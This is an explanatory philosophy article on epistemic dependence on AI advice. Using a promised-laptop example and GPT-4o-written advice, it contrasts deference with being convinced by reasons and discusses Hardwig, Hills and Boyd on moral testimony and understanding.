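# Epistemic Dependence on AI: Deference and Being Convinced by Reasons

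## What it means to depend on a source

A belief is epistemically dependent when its justification rests on the reliability of someone or something other than the believer. Most of what anyone believes about medicine, history or tomorrow's weather is dependent in this way, and philosophers disagree about when such dependence is reasonable and what its drawbacks are. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have broadened the debate because people now ask them for advice as well as facts, including advice on moral questions.

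Suppose you have promised to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200. Before he collects it, a stranger online offers you $300, and you ask a language model what to do. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used this case in an experiment on moral advice, *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. They took it from a 2019 collection of everyday moral conflicts by Singer and colleagues, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a short paragraph of advice for each side. The reasons given for selling to the uncle were trust, integrity and the relationship, along with a prediction that his gratitude would bring more fulfilment than the money. The reasons given for selling to the stranger were that the $300 was a fair market opportunity and that the uncle would understand, along with suggestions for what the extra $100 might pay for.

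Requests for this sort of help are fairly common. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 49 percent use chatbots and 10 percent use them for emotional support or advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 639,000 conversations with the company's Claude models from March and April 2026 and found that users asked what they personally should do in about 6 percent of them. Anthropic sorted these requests into nine topics, including ethics, but placed each conversation only under its most prominent topic, so a question like the laptop one could easily have been placed under finance or relationships.

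### Testimony, justification and defeaters

Suppose the model says in one sentence that you should sell the laptop to your uncle, and you believe it. You have relied on testimony, which means you believe something because someone or something told you it is so. Your belief is justified if your grounds are good enough to make it reasonable to hold. A justified belief can still be false, so a timetable justifies the belief that a train leaves at 8:15 even on a morning when the train has broken down. In the laptop case, all your justification comes through the model. If its answers to such questions are usually right, and you have some reason to think so, your belief is reasonably well justified. If you have no such reason, your belief is unjustified, even if it happens to be correct.

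Suppose the model had told you to take the $300, and a week later you learn that the company running it earns a commission from the online marketplace. This is a defeater, which is information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. The advice may still have been right, but the model's word no longer gives you much reason to think so. A defeater can also concern the matter itself without making the source less trustworthy, as when your uncle mentions that he turned down another laptop because he was counting on yours.

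Knowing that something is so is different from understanding why it is so. *Moral Testimony*, an introductory essay by Curtis, illustrates this with a formula in physics, which you can know without understanding why it contains the particular constant it does. Similarly, even if the one-sentence answer in favour of your uncle is true, and the model is reliable enough for you to know it, you may have no idea why it is true. Suppose your uncle then rings to say that he has bought a different machine and you needn't keep yours for him. If you understand that the promise was the reason for selling to him, you will see at once that you are now free to take the $300, but if you have only the verdict, you will have to ask the model again.

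### Hardwig's argument

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that a conscientious person would be making a mistake if she kept such second-hand beliefs to a minimum. Hardwig starts with a list of his own beliefs, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car stalls because the carburetor needs rebuilding, and that his irregular heartbeat is a premature ventricular contraction. He doesn't have the evidence for any of these. He can imagine what it would take to get the evidence for any one of them, but not getting it for all of them, because there is too much of it and much of it is accessible only after years of training.

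Hardwig's argument concerns two people, A and B, and a proposition p. A has evidence for p, meaning anything that counts toward establishing that p is true, including sound arguments. B has no such evidence but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. Hardwig claims that this is enough to make B's belief in p rational.

He argues that B's reasons are evidence that A has carried out the inquiry p requires, not evidence for p itself. When B learns of A's studies, the case for p gets no stronger, because the studies already existed. A chain of people who each cite the next supports nothing unless it ends with someone who has looked into the matter.

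One can dispute this, because a reliable person's saying that p surely makes p more likely from B's point of view, and Landes and colleagues describe testimony as having evidential weight. Hardwig anticipated the objection and thought it mattered little. Most of his argument requires only that B's reasons depend on A's, which is true however broadly one uses the word "evidence".

So far, B might simply not have got round to checking. Hardwig thinks the conclusion also holds when B is unable to check. B may lack the competence to carry out the inquiry, perhaps permanently, and may be unable to judge the merits of A's evidence, or even to understand it or see how it bears on p. Hardwig uses himself as an example. He struggled unsuccessfully with freshman calculus, cannot read the books and articles that support his belief in relativity, and suspects that no amount of effort would change this.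 He still counts the belief as rational, because otherwise a very large share of the beliefs of people in any complex culture would be irrational, and the more their culture found out, the less rational they would become. He considers that absurd, and it is hard to disagree.

One objection is that if you can't check what an expert tells you, you should learn enough to check it. It comes from a tradition that Hardwig traces through Descartes and Kant, who made it a maxim to think for oneself. Hardwig grants that people can choose where to be intellectually independent, and that a sufficiently talented person could perhaps avoid relying on any given expert. But nobody can do this in every field, and a person who tried would end up with "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested" beliefs. Vetting the experts doesn't restore independence either. If you trust your cardiologist because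 other doctors vouch for her, you still depend on those doctors' word.

Hardwig then draws the stronger conclusion that a layperson who has good reason to think expert opinion exists generally ought not to make up her own mind. She may raise objections, but only people with the relevant training can tell whether an objection is any good, and she may have to accept that hers fails even though it still looks good to her. In his view, even a patient whose doctors disagree should not read up on the illness and then make her own diagnosis. This conclusion goes further than his earlier steps support. A belief can be rational even if the believer lacks the evidence for it, but that alone doesn't show that she should give no weight to the evidence she does have. Later writers on authority disagree about whether she should.

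Hardwig does allow a layperson to refuse an expert's word on certain grounds, all of which concern the source. The expert may have a stake in the outcome. He may be lying, refusing to admit a mistake in order to protect his standing, covering for his peers, or giving way to pressure from others in his field. Hardwig adds that such charges are far more damaging when a layperson raises them than when a colleague does. A colleague can test the argument whatever the expert's motives, but a layperson who has only the expert's word has nothing to rely on once that word is in doubt. The same applies to the chatbot with a commission. If it had only told you to take the $300, the commission would leave you with no reason to do so, but if it had pointed out something you could assess for yourself, you would still have that.

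In the last part of the paper, Hardwig argues that experts are themselves laypeople for most of their work. His example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. One of them, William Bugg, told him that building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data perhaps another 50. Five groups in different places then analyzed the data. All this work went into isolating and measuring 47 events. Many of the authors would not know how a given number in the physics paper was obtained. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result required it. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither experimentalists nor theorists could have designed and built the apparatus.

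Hardwig then reduces the example to a pattern involving five researchers. A establishes m, and B establishes n. C takes A's word for m, knows that m implies o, and concludes o. D takes B's word for n and C's word for o, knows that n and o together imply p, and concludes p. E hears p from D. No single person in the chain has all the evidence for p. If that means nobody knows p, then a great deal of modern science isn't knowledge, a conclusion Hardwig thinks few will want. He offers two alternatives. Either a person can know something vicariously, without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding what she knows, or the community of researchers knows it and no individual does. He suspects that people will find the second easier to accept, since it preserves the old idea that a knower must understand what she knows. Both are uncomfortable for anyone who thinks of knowledge as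 something each person builds for herself.

If Hardwig is right about even the modest part of this, dependence is not in itself a failing, and a critic of asking a language model about the laptop needs a more specific objection. She might say that users lack good reasons to believe that the model has good reasons. Hardwig's expert has carried out an inquiry, and it is not obvious that a language model has. When it gives the going price of a second-hand laptop, it may only be relaying reports that, one hopes, trace back to people who checked. Or she might say that moral questions are different, and that you shouldn't simply adopt even a trustworthy answer to them.

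Hardwig's paper doesn't rule out the second complaint. He restricts the argument to propositions for which there is evidence, and he doesn't try to say how far expertise extends. He mentions moral reasoning only in a footnote, which refers to his earlier article about dialogue between presumed epistemic equals, whereas his case for deference concerns people who are unequal.

### The puzzle of pure moral testimony

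When a prominent physicist tells you that there are more than four phases of matter, you believe it, and nobody faults you for not checking. Moral questions seem to work differently. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) asks whether you could decide if eating meat is permissible by asking a friend, trusting her answer and acting on it. No one objects to your trusting her about whether animals can suffer, at least if she is in a position to know, or to your taking her moral advice, so long as you assess it critically. But it seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong, or that it isn't, just because she says so.

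Curtis illustrates the same reaction with the answers we accept when we ask people why they believe something. We accept "a colleague told me" from someone who believes that it is raining, but we expect her to say more if she believes that eating meat is wrong.

The friend offers what is called pure moral testimony, a moral verdict without reasons, such as "it is wrong to eat meat". If she adds that eating meat supports farming practices that cause too much suffering, her testimony is still moral but no longer pure, because you now have a consideration to weigh. When you trust her pure testimony, you defer to her, meaning that you believe the verdict because she says it.

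Hills is wary of presenting the puzzle as a contrast between moral and non-moral testimony, as people often do, because morality may not be the only subject on which relying on testimony seems doubtful. Similar doubts arise about taking someone's word on aesthetic matters, such as whether a painting you have never seen is beautiful. She instead asks how it can be unacceptable, or even peculiar, to trust your friend if you could acquire knowledge by doing so.

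Put like this, the puzzle rests on three assumptions, and the laptop case can stand in for meat.

- There is moral knowledge. It is possible to know that you should keep the promise to your uncle, and not merely to feel strongly about it.
- Trusting moral testimony can give you that knowledge. If your friend knows that you should keep the promise and tells you so, you can come to know it too.
- Knowledge is always worth having, or at any rate it is always acceptable to gain knowledge of truths that are relevant and significant. Whether to break your word to your uncle this week is presumably such a truth.

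If all three assumptions are true, a person who declines her friend's word and insists on working the question out alone seems to be turning down something valuable for no reason. Anyone who thinks she is right to decline must therefore reject one of the assumptions. Some philosophers instead hold that the sense of oddness is a mistake.

Doubt about the source explains only part of this reluctance, which makes the puzzle harder to dissolve. People do have such doubts, and with good reason on moral questions, since there are no accredited moral experts and there is a great deal of disagreement. But Hills points out that we also think it is important to consider the matter ourselves. General worries about the reliability of moral judgement can't explain that thought, because they apply to our own judgement just as much as to our friend's. Among philosophers who share the reluctance, some find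 deference on moral questions unacceptable and others find it merely less than ideal. They also disagree about whether the reasons against it are moral, epistemic or both.

Users of a language model seldom face the puzzle in its pure form. Both of GPT-4o's paragraphs about the laptop gave reasons, some better than others. A reader could weigh those reasons and make up her own mind, or she could skim them, notice the recommendation, and follow it because the system usually seems to get things right. The text would be the same in both cases, and her decision might be too.

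## How deference differs from being convinced by reasons

A reader who weighs GPT-4o's reasons and one who skims them and takes the recommendation may both sell the laptop to the uncle, but they differ in what sustains their belief. Landes and colleagues say that you defer when you believe something because a source says so and give the source's word considerable weight as evidence. Reasons convince you when you use your own knowledge and reasoning to judge that the considerations offered support changing your mind.

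They illustrate this with a friend who tells you that buying a certain bicycle would be a terrible idea. He knows nothing about your taste in bicycles, so you ignore him. Then he reminds you that you only need it to ride five flat, paved miles to work, and that the full-suspension mountain bike you picked would be slow, uncomfortable and a waste of money. You change your mind, and you would do so even if you thought little of his judgement.

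The grounds for a belief can change after you form it. Say the model tells you in one sentence to sell to your uncle, and you accept that. On the drive to his house you remember that he has been waiting all week because you gave him your word, and it strikes you that breaking it for $100 would be shabby. You no longer need the model's say-so to sustain the belief, although you would never have formed it otherwise. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai 2024), a paper on the design of AI systems that give moral advice, likewise treats deference as a matter of what helps to form a belief and, more importantly, what sustains it.

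The possibility of such a change is a reason to listen in the first place. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013), which disagrees with Hills, grants that testimony gives at best knowledge without understanding, but denies that this shows we would understand more by ignoring reliable testimony. Taking a verdict on trust may lead you to look for the reasons behind it.

### Telling, showing and pointing at the window

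An early version of the distinction comes from the philosophy of language. In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) asked what it is for a person to mean something by what she does, which led him to distinguish telling from "deliberately and openly letting someone know". In his example, Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist on a platter. He wants her to believe that John is dead and to recognize that he wants this, but he hasn't told her that John is dead, because she can see the head for herself.

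Grice then compares two ways of making Mr. X suspicious about his wife. You might show him a photograph of another man being unduly familiar with her, or draw him a picture of the same scene. The photograph would work even if you had left it in his room by accident. The drawing works only if he takes you to be informing him of something, since otherwise it might be a doodle. Grice concludes that to mean something by an utterance is, roughly, to intend it to produce a belief through the audience's recognition of that intention. When you tell people something, rather than show them, their recognition of what you are trying to do has to play a part in convincing them.

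Hills shifted attention from the speaker's intentions to what the learner ends up with. In a 2020 paper, she distinguishes two methods of teaching. Transmission, the familiar kind of learning from testimony, gives the learner second-hand knowledge, while propagation gives first-hand knowledge.

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai distinguish "deference" from "inspiration" with an example of two people deciding whether to go for a walk. Rahij notices that it has started to rain. He can tell Sonja, who trusts him and will believe it, or he can point at the window so that she turns around and sees the rain herself. Either way, she learns that it is raining and gains a reason to stay in. In the first case she defers to him as an authority, while in the second he only prompts her to look, which is inspiration. Similarly, a science teacher can tell a class that earthworms prefer cold, damp places or set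 up an experiment in which the pupils watch where the worms go.

Deference lets us learn more than being convinced by reasons does, as Hardwig's belief in relativity shows. How much we can learn from reasons depends on our own patience, knowledge and ability, but the source doesn't have to be an expert, or even sincere.

In a note, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai describe their choice among these pairs of terms as stylistic and doubt that it matters. Their terms closely match Hills's, although hers describe the spread of knowledge, and people can just as easily defer to a false verdict or find a bad argument convincing. Grice's distinction differs more. A friend who argues aloud that you should keep your promise means what he says, so in Grice's sense he is telling you things, yet you may accept his conclusion only because the argument is good. The photograph also leaves Mr. X more dependent on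 the person who shows it than Sonja is on Rahij. If Mr. X learns that this person fakes photographs, he loses his grounds for suspicion, whereas Sonja doesn't have to think about Rahij's honesty once she has looked outside.

### Taking the source away

We can test what a belief rests on by asking how much of it would survive learning that the source is worthless. If Sonja believes it is raining only because Rahij said so, and then discovers that he makes remarks about the weather at random, she should go back to not knowing whether it is raining. If she has seen the rain herself, she can keep her belief, because the discovery is a defeater only for what she took from Rahij on trust.

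"Worthless" has to mean that the source's answers have no connection with the truth. A source that always lies is useful, because you can believe the opposite of whatever it says. The test also concerns what it would be reasonable to believe after the discovery. People sometimes keep a belief out of habit or pride after losing their grounds for it, and that doesn't show that they had other grounds.

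Probability makes the test more exact. Suppose you start with a probability of 0.50 that you should sell the laptop to your uncle, and an advisor then tells you that you should. The advisor gets questions like this right 80 percent of the time, whichever answer is correct, so it would say "sell to your uncle" with probability 0.8 if that were the right answer and 0.2 if it were the wrong one. Under Bayes' rule for updating on evidence, you multiply your odds by the ratio of those two probabilities, which takes them from 1:1 to 4:1, or a probability of 0.80. You then discover that the advisor picks its answers at random. It was just as likely to say "sell to your uncle" either way, so its advice gave you no reason to change your probability, which should return to 0.50.

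Suppose you had already thought about the promise before asking, judged it a good reason, and moved from even odds to 2:1, a probability of 0.67. The same advice multiplies your odds by four, to 8:1, or 0.89. When you learn that the advisor's answers were random, you remove that factor and return to 0.67. Someone who relied only on her own reasons and gave the advisor's word no weight would have stayed at 0.67.

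| What the belief rests on | While you trust the advisor | Once you learn that it answers at random |
|---|---|---|
| The advisor's word | 4:1 (0.80) | 1:1 (0.50) |
| The advisor's word and your own reasons | 8:1 (0.89) | 2:1 (0.67) |
| Your own reasons | 2:1 (0.67) | 2:1 (0.67) |

The size of the fall is a poor measure of how much weight you gave the advisor. The advisor's word quadrupled your odds in both cases, but your probability falls by 30 points if you had no reasons of your own and by 22 if you did. Someone who started at odds of 19:1, a probability of 0.95, would rise to 76:1 and later fall by less than four points, even though she trusted the advisor just as much.

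Multiplying the two factors also assumes that the advisor's verdict and your reasons are independent, given the right answer. However your own reasons looked to you, the advisor must be 80 percent likely to say that selling to your uncle is right if it is right, and 20 percent likely to say so if it is wrong. This assumption will often be false, because you and the advisor may both be considering the same promise. In the extreme case, the advisor has already considered everything you noticed, and your reasons add nothing once you know its verdict. The two together then justify only 4:1, so you should have been at 0.80, not 0.89. You still end up at 0.67 after the discovery, because it doesn't weaken your own reasons.

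Independence is especially doubtful when someone disagrees with you about evidence you both have. Marcus Lee and his co-authors contrast a person who hears testimony before forming a view with one who already holds the opposite view, based on evidence the testifier can also see. The testimony gives the second person no new facts about the question, but it does suggest that she may have misjudged the facts she has. If she becomes less confident for that reason alone, she is deferring to some extent. If she rechecks her reasoning and finds the mistake, she no longer needs to rely on the person who prompted her to look.

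All these figures are idealized. Nobody has a reliable score for an advisor on moral questions, and a score of 80 percent only makes sense if moral questions have right answers. Philosophers also disagree about whether you should add a better judge's opinion to your own reasons, as the calculation does, or let it replace them.

### Hard cases

The person at 0.89 shows partial deference, in which a belief rests partly on a source's word and partly on the believer's own assessment of reasons. For example, you might give up on the mountain bike partly because your friend's points were good and partly because you trust his opinion. Some philosophers would not call this deference, because they reserve the word for cases in which testimony completely overrides a person's other reasons. Landes and colleagues require only that the testimony carry considerable weight. They follow Worsnip, Lane and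 Napolitano (2025), whose *Authority or Autonomy?* reviews philosophical and psychological work on deference to experts. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, use the word even more loosely, for taking other people's opinions and the shape of a debate very seriously when deliberating. In their sense, it seems, you could defer to someone and still end up disagreeing with her.

"Considerable" is vague, and even a small contribution can decide what you do. Suppose you would give up the extra $100 only if your confidence that you should were at least 0.75. Your own reasons bring you most of the way there, to 0.67, and the advisor raises your confidence to 0.89, so you sell to your uncle. Without the advisor, you would have taken the stranger's $300.

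A long exchange with a model is harder to classify. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* distinguishes predominantly deferential testimony from predominantly cooperative testimony. The word "predominantly" seems right, because in one conversation a user may take one claim on trust, dispute another and work out a third for herself. It then makes more sense to classify each belief separately than to classify the whole conversation.

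#### A joke that turns out to be true

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai imagine Sonja as a biologist writing up her results. She and Rahij have a running joke in which one says to the other, "I read your new paper, you really messed up the stats". When he makes the joke over coffee, she thinks back to her draft and realizes that she did make a mistake in the analysis. Rahij didn't know about the mistake and wasn't trying to inform her of anything, so she had no testimony to rely on. Her belief easily passes the test because she knew from the start that his remark was worthless as evidence. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai add that she could have found the error after mishearing gibberish from a text-to-speech program. So a language model can prompt someone to see something for herself whether or not the model has beliefs or intentions.

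In another version, Rahij jokingly asks whether she ran the right tests, and she laughs it off. Billy, a colleague with extensive training in statistics, then asks the same question seriously, and she has good reason to check. Her trust in Billy explains why she checks, but it doesn't support what she finds. The error would still be in her draft if he turned out to be a fraud. Trust still affects which errors she finds, because she looks where people she trusts tell her to look. A source can exploit this by pointing only to considerations on one side, even if each is sound.

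#### Reasons accepted on trust

Suppose the model writes that a promise made casually over dinner binds you as much as one made in writing. You had never thought about this, and you accept the claim because the model is usually right about such things. You can now give a reason for selling to your uncle, but you believe it is a good reason only because the model said so. If you learn that the model answers at random, you lose that reason and whatever you concluded from it.

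Philosophers disagree about how much someone in this position has gained. Jones and Schroeter (2014) hold that testimony can pass on knowledge of moral reasons, and that a person who learns of a reason this way can act for that reason. According to their account, Tobias Steinig denies that testimony can pass on such knowledge, while Hills accepts that it can but denies that it enables a person to act for the reason, because testimony doesn't pass on understanding. Whoever is right, a person can believe that something is a reason simply because a source told her it is. Her ability to recite reasons therefore doesn't show that they convinced her.

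#### Reasons since forgotten

Suppose that last spring you worked through the arguments about eating meat with a model's help, judged them one at a time, and stopped eating meat. You now remember the conclusion and that you were careful, but none of the arguments, so you are relying on your past self much as you might rely on a witness. You can reasonably keep your belief even if you learn that the model had put its arguments together at random, because the belief rests on your own earlier assessment. But you would have a reason to doubt it if you learned that you had a high fever that week.

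This isn't deference to the model. But if someone asks whether the same conclusion applies to oysters, you can't answer any better than a person who took the model's word from the start. The survival test can't detect this problem because it removes only the model. To detect it, you would have to ask whether you still grasp the reasons, which is part of what philosophers mean by moral understanding.

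#### Facts accepted on trust

Most moral arguments have some factual premises, and people take many of these on trust, much as they would take a friend's word that the taco truck is open (an example from *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The model might report that second-hand laptops like yours are scarce this month, so your uncle will struggle to find another if you let him down. You accept the report and judge for yourself that this makes letting him down worse. If the model proves worthless as a source, you lose the factual premise and with it this argument for selling to him, but you can still judge that letting him down would be worse if he would struggle to find another.

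Applying the test to each premise separately shows that you deferred about the market but made up your own mind about the morality. Deferring only on the facts is the ordinary kind of dependence that Hardwig thought nobody could avoid. But facts and moral judgments are sometimes hard to separate. When GPT-4o advised selling to the stranger, it called the $300 "a fair market opportunity". Whether it is fair to take that price after promising the laptop to someone else is a moral question, so a reader who accepts the whole phrase takes a moral claim on trust along with a factual one.

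### Central and peripheral routes

Psychologists who study persuasion draw a similar distinction. In 1986 Richard Petty and John Cacioppo described two routes by which a message can change someone's mind. On the central route, people think carefully about the issue. On the peripheral route, they respond to cues such as how expert or trustworthy the speaker seems. Landes and colleagues place attention to reasons on the central route and reliance on the source on the peripheral route. They also note that both can influence a person at once, as in partial deference.

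The match is imperfect because Petty and Cacioppo were describing how people process a message, whereas the philosophers want to know what justifies the resulting belief. A patient may spend a week comparing surgeons' records and asking other doctors about them, then take the best surgeon's word on whether to operate. She has thought hard, but only about the source, so she is still deferring. Landes and colleagues say that it is often rational to attend to a source's credibility. By contrast, someone who is about to take the $300 may hear "but you promised him" and see at once that she shouldn't, judging the reason for herself with almost no thought.

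Reasons can also act as a peripheral cue. A reader sees four fluent sentences that mention trust and integrity, thinks the advice looks sensible, and adopts it without considering whether those values settle this case. Landes and colleagues raised the possibility that their own participants deferred because the advice showed signs of quality, even if they ignored the quality of the advisor. So when people follow advice regardless of the advisor's reputation, the reasons may still not have convinced them.

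The survival test is also harder to apply to this kind of reader. She may be unmoved to learn that the model has a bad record, because she was relying on how sensible the advice looked. To take away that support, you would have to show her that advice which looks this sensible is right no more often than chance. Even that wouldn't matter if she had weighed the promise herself.

### Suggestion, anchoring and permission

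A person who defers and a person who is convinced by reasons both treat something as grounds for a belief, but advice can also influence people without giving them any grounds. Near the end of his paper, Grice imagines telling a man that he wants him to blush whenever he hears Grice grunt in a special way. The man then blushes each time he recognizes the grunt. Grice doesn't think the grunt means anything, because meaning something requires the man's recognition of the intention to be "a reason and not merely a cause".

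Suggestion can affect beliefs in much the same way. If a model keeps mentioning in passing how easygoing your uncle sounds, you may feel that he won't mind losing the laptop, without having considered the question or decided to trust the model about it. In anchoring, a number shifts a later estimate toward it, even when the number is irrelevant. You ask how much to offer your uncle to make up for selling to the stranger, and the model mentions $50. You think that is too much and settle on $40. Had it mentioned $10, you might have thought that stingy and settled on $15. You rejected the model's figure in either case, so you hardly deferred to it, and no reason it gave you explains the difference between $40 and $15.

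The two categories are therefore not exhaustive, which limits what the survival test can show. If a belief loses its support when the source proves worthless, it rested on the source's word. But if a person keeps the belief after that discovery, she may have good reasons for it or no grounds for it. Asking for her reasons doesn't settle the matter, since people can make up reasons afterwards. A better check is to take away the reason she gives. If she says that the promise convinced her, and her uncle then releases her from it, she should become more willing to take the $300. If she doesn't, her belief probably didn't rest on the promise.

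Permission is different because it can change what people do without changing what they believe. Perhaps you wanted the $300 all along and thought it was probably all right to take it. The model answers that it is fine, and you go ahead. You may be no surer than before, but you now have its approval, and if your uncle is hurt you can say that you took advice. If you learn that the model answered at random, you lose that excuse, although your opinion of the sale hasn't changed. If you had instead had real doubts and the model's approval had settled them, you would have deferred. An observer who saw only your choice could not tell the two cases apart, because in both you asked, got a yes and took the money.

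## What moral understanding is and whether it can be passed on

If two people both sell the laptop to the uncle, perhaps only one of them grasps why that is right. Philosophers call this grasp moral understanding. Much of the debate about whether one person can pass it on to another starts from Hills's account.

### Six abilities

In the laptop case, let p be the claim that you should sell to your uncle, and let q be the reason, that you promised him the laptop. Hills holds that you understand why p if you judge that p, judge that q is why p, and can successfully do six things in the right sort of circumstances. Some of the six involve similar cases, so suppose also that you told a stranger you would hold your old sofa for her until Saturday, and your cousin asks for it on Thursday.

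1. You can follow someone else's explanation of why p. When a friend points out that your uncle stopped looking for a laptop because he had your word, you see how this bears on the sale.
2. You can explain why p in your own words, without repeating your friend's.
3. You can infer p, or that p is probably true, from q. If you remember the promise before anyone has advised you, you conclude that you should probably sell to your uncle.
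4. You can infer a similar conclusion from a similar reason. You told the stranger you would hold the sofa, so you conclude that your cousin can't have it.
5. You can supply q when you hear only that p. If someone says that you should sell to your uncle, you can answer that this is because you promised.
6. You can supply the right explanation for a similar conclusion. If your flatmate says that your cousin shouldn't get the sofa, you can say why not.

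The promise and the family tie favoured the same buyer for the laptop, but they favour different people for the sofa. A person who has only the model's verdict about the laptop therefore can't settle who gets the sofa, and "sell to your uncle" could even mislead her into thinking that family comes first. GPT-4o's advice mentioned the relationship as well as trust and integrity, so a reader could memorize all its reasons and still wrongly give the sofa to her cousin.

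You also can't understand why something is true unless it is true. If you ought to take the $300, then nobody understands why you should sell to your uncle, no matter how well they explain it or how sure they feel.

The abilities can come apart. Hills quotes a case from Karen Jones about a man named Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism and racism but bad at recognizing them. He notices blatant instances. With subtler ones, he can sometimes see that the word "sexist" applies once somebody has explained why, but he can't work out how to apply it to the next case. Peter can follow an explanation, at least some of the time, and still lacks what he would need to manage without one. (Jones's own point was that he should have taken the word of the women who told him that certain men were sexist.)

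Other philosophers would change the list. In *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Kenneth Boyd cites a list by Philip Nickel that includes judging whether someone else who makes the same claim is justified in believing it, and acting on the claim when appropriate. Hills's six are all abilities to explain and infer, so a person could have all six and still take the $300. Whether she then fails to understand, or understands and behaves badly, depends partly on how we use the word "understand".

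Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, raises the more serious objection that Hills's conception is too narrow. She takes moral understanding to be the ability to know right from wrong, and argues that Hills can't explain, among other things, why first-personal experience is important for achieving it. Someone who waited all week for something a relative had promised him, and then saw it sold to a higher bidder, seems to know something about broken promises that a clever person without that experience might miss. Hills could answer that the experience matters because it sharpens the abilities on her list, but that is less convincing for a person who can already explain everything correctly and has never been let down. If such a person still lacks some understanding, hearing more reasons may not supply it.

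### Why telling is usually not enough

Hills doesn't deny that testimony can give people moral knowledge, and she rejects two arguments that it can't. The first is that moral knowledge is know-how, like knowing how to swim, which few people learn by listening to instructions. She agrees that some of it is, such as knowing how to be kind without being patronising. But the claim that you should be kind and not patronising is a proposition, and she sees no reason why you couldn't learn it from someone. The second argument is that you can't know a moral claim unless you understand it, and can't understand it without access to the reasons why it is true. Hills replies that people understand the sentence "that remark was unkind" even when they don't know what made the remark unkind.

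Understanding is another matter. Hills thinks that testimony usually can't pass it on, and her argument can be set out in three premises, of which she leaves the last unstated:

- Understanding why something is right consists in a set of abilities.
- People acquire such abilities through practice.
- Being told something is not practice.

Understanding may not consist in the abilities, even if people who understand generally have them. For Boyd, a person who understands why p has a mental representation of how p and the reasons for it fit together, and also has abilities that give her some control over p and related claims. If the abilities follow from the representation, then anything that supplied the representation would supply the understanding, and a few sentences might do that. Some people also treat others fairly all their lives but, when asked why, can say only that anything else wouldn't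 be right. They can't explain in their own words, so on Hills's list they don't understand, which seems harsh.

The claim about practice is doubtful for easy cases. Someone who hears "don't slam the door, the baby's asleep" understands at once. Lawler (2018), in *Understanding why, knowing why, and cognitive achievements*, argues that grasping very simple causal connections is not a cognitive achievement in the strong sense, roughly one that takes notable skill or effort. She was responding to Duncan Pritchard's view that understanding why is always such an achievement, not to Hills, but if she is right, some understanding takes very little skill or effort. A defender of Hills can reply that the person at the door has had years of practice with noise, sleep and babies. But this reply weakens the premise, because understanding may then require practice at some point but not on the question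 at hand. A person who has already practised could therefore come to understand by being told the one thing they were missing.

Being told something can count as practice, depending on what the speaker says and what the hearer does with it. A bare verdict gives the hearer nothing to practise on. But following an explanation is one of the six abilities, so a hearer who works out how a reason supports the conclusion is exercising that ability. She exercises more of the six if her advisor asks whether she would also keep a promise to a stranger. Hills seems to welcome such teaching. Jones and Schroeter (2014), in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*, report that she stresses active learning and teachers who use analogies. Hills's later distinction between transmission and propagation also allows for teaching that leaves the learner with first-hand knowledge. Her argument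 is therefore strong against verdicts, and against explanations that the hearer merely accepts, but it doesn't count against explanations that the hearer follows.

### Whether understanding is more than knowledge

Many philosophers think that understanding why something is so is the same as knowing why it is so. This view is called reductionism because it reduces understanding to a kind of knowledge. If it is right, and testimony passes on knowledge, then testimony ought to pass on understanding too.

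Boyd recounts Sliwa's example of two friends, Mary, who understands why eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor, who knows only that it is wrong. (The example assumes that it is.) According to reductionists, Mary simply knows more than Eleanor, including some crucial reasons, and if she tells Eleanor those reasons, Eleanor will understand too. Sliwa adds that people can get different amounts of knowledge from the same words, because what they already know determines how many possibilities they can rule out.

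Hills replies that you can know why p without being able to explain a similar claim or infer it from a similar reason. Jones and Schroeter agree with her on this point. They describe someone who knows on good authority that solidarity with fellow union members supports going on strike now, but who doesn't grasp why it does in this situation, given everything else that bears on the decision. One sign of this, they say, is that she can't decide correctly in similar but somewhat different cases.

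A reductionist can say that the striker only lacks some facts. Perhaps nobody has told her that the employer is counting on the workers to split, or that those who stay at work will weaken the position of those who don't, and she will understand once she is told. This may well work, but only if she sees how the new facts bear on the strike. Someone could tell her that too, but she would then have to see how it applied to the next dispute, at a firm where half the staff are on temporary contracts. At some point she has to draw a conclusion that nobody has drawn for her. A determined reductionist could call even this a kind of knowledge, but it would be hard to pass on by saying it.

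Hills makes much the same reply to philosophers who argue that know-how is itself propositional knowledge. On their view, a cyclist knows how to ride by knowing that a certain way of riding is a way for her to ride. If they are right, understanding could resemble know-how and still be propositional knowledge. Hills points out that these philosophers also accept that know-how is difficult to pass on by testimony. She thinks what matters is whether understanding differs from ordinary propositional knowledge in ways that affect whether to trust testimony, and that it plausibly does.

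This is a sensible way to handle a dispute that is partly about labels. But "difficult" is weaker than "impossible", and not all know-how is difficult to pass on. If a stiff door opens only when you lift the handle, one sentence can teach you how to open it, because you already know how to lift a handle. Some moral understanding might be like this.

### Cooperative testimony

Boyd thinks that it is. He offers two cases in which he thinks a single remark gives someone moral understanding.

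Sarah knows she shouldn't hit her sister to win an argument, because that would hurt her sister and causing pain is bad. She has never thought about her brother's suffering, and she hits him when they quarrel over a toy. Her mother tells her that hitting her brother is just as wrong as hitting her sister. In the other case, Sascha believes it is wrong to eat intelligent creatures, because their lives are worth more than the pleasure of eating them. He orders cuttlefish at a restaurant, and his sister Audrey tells him he shouldn't eat them because they are really smart.

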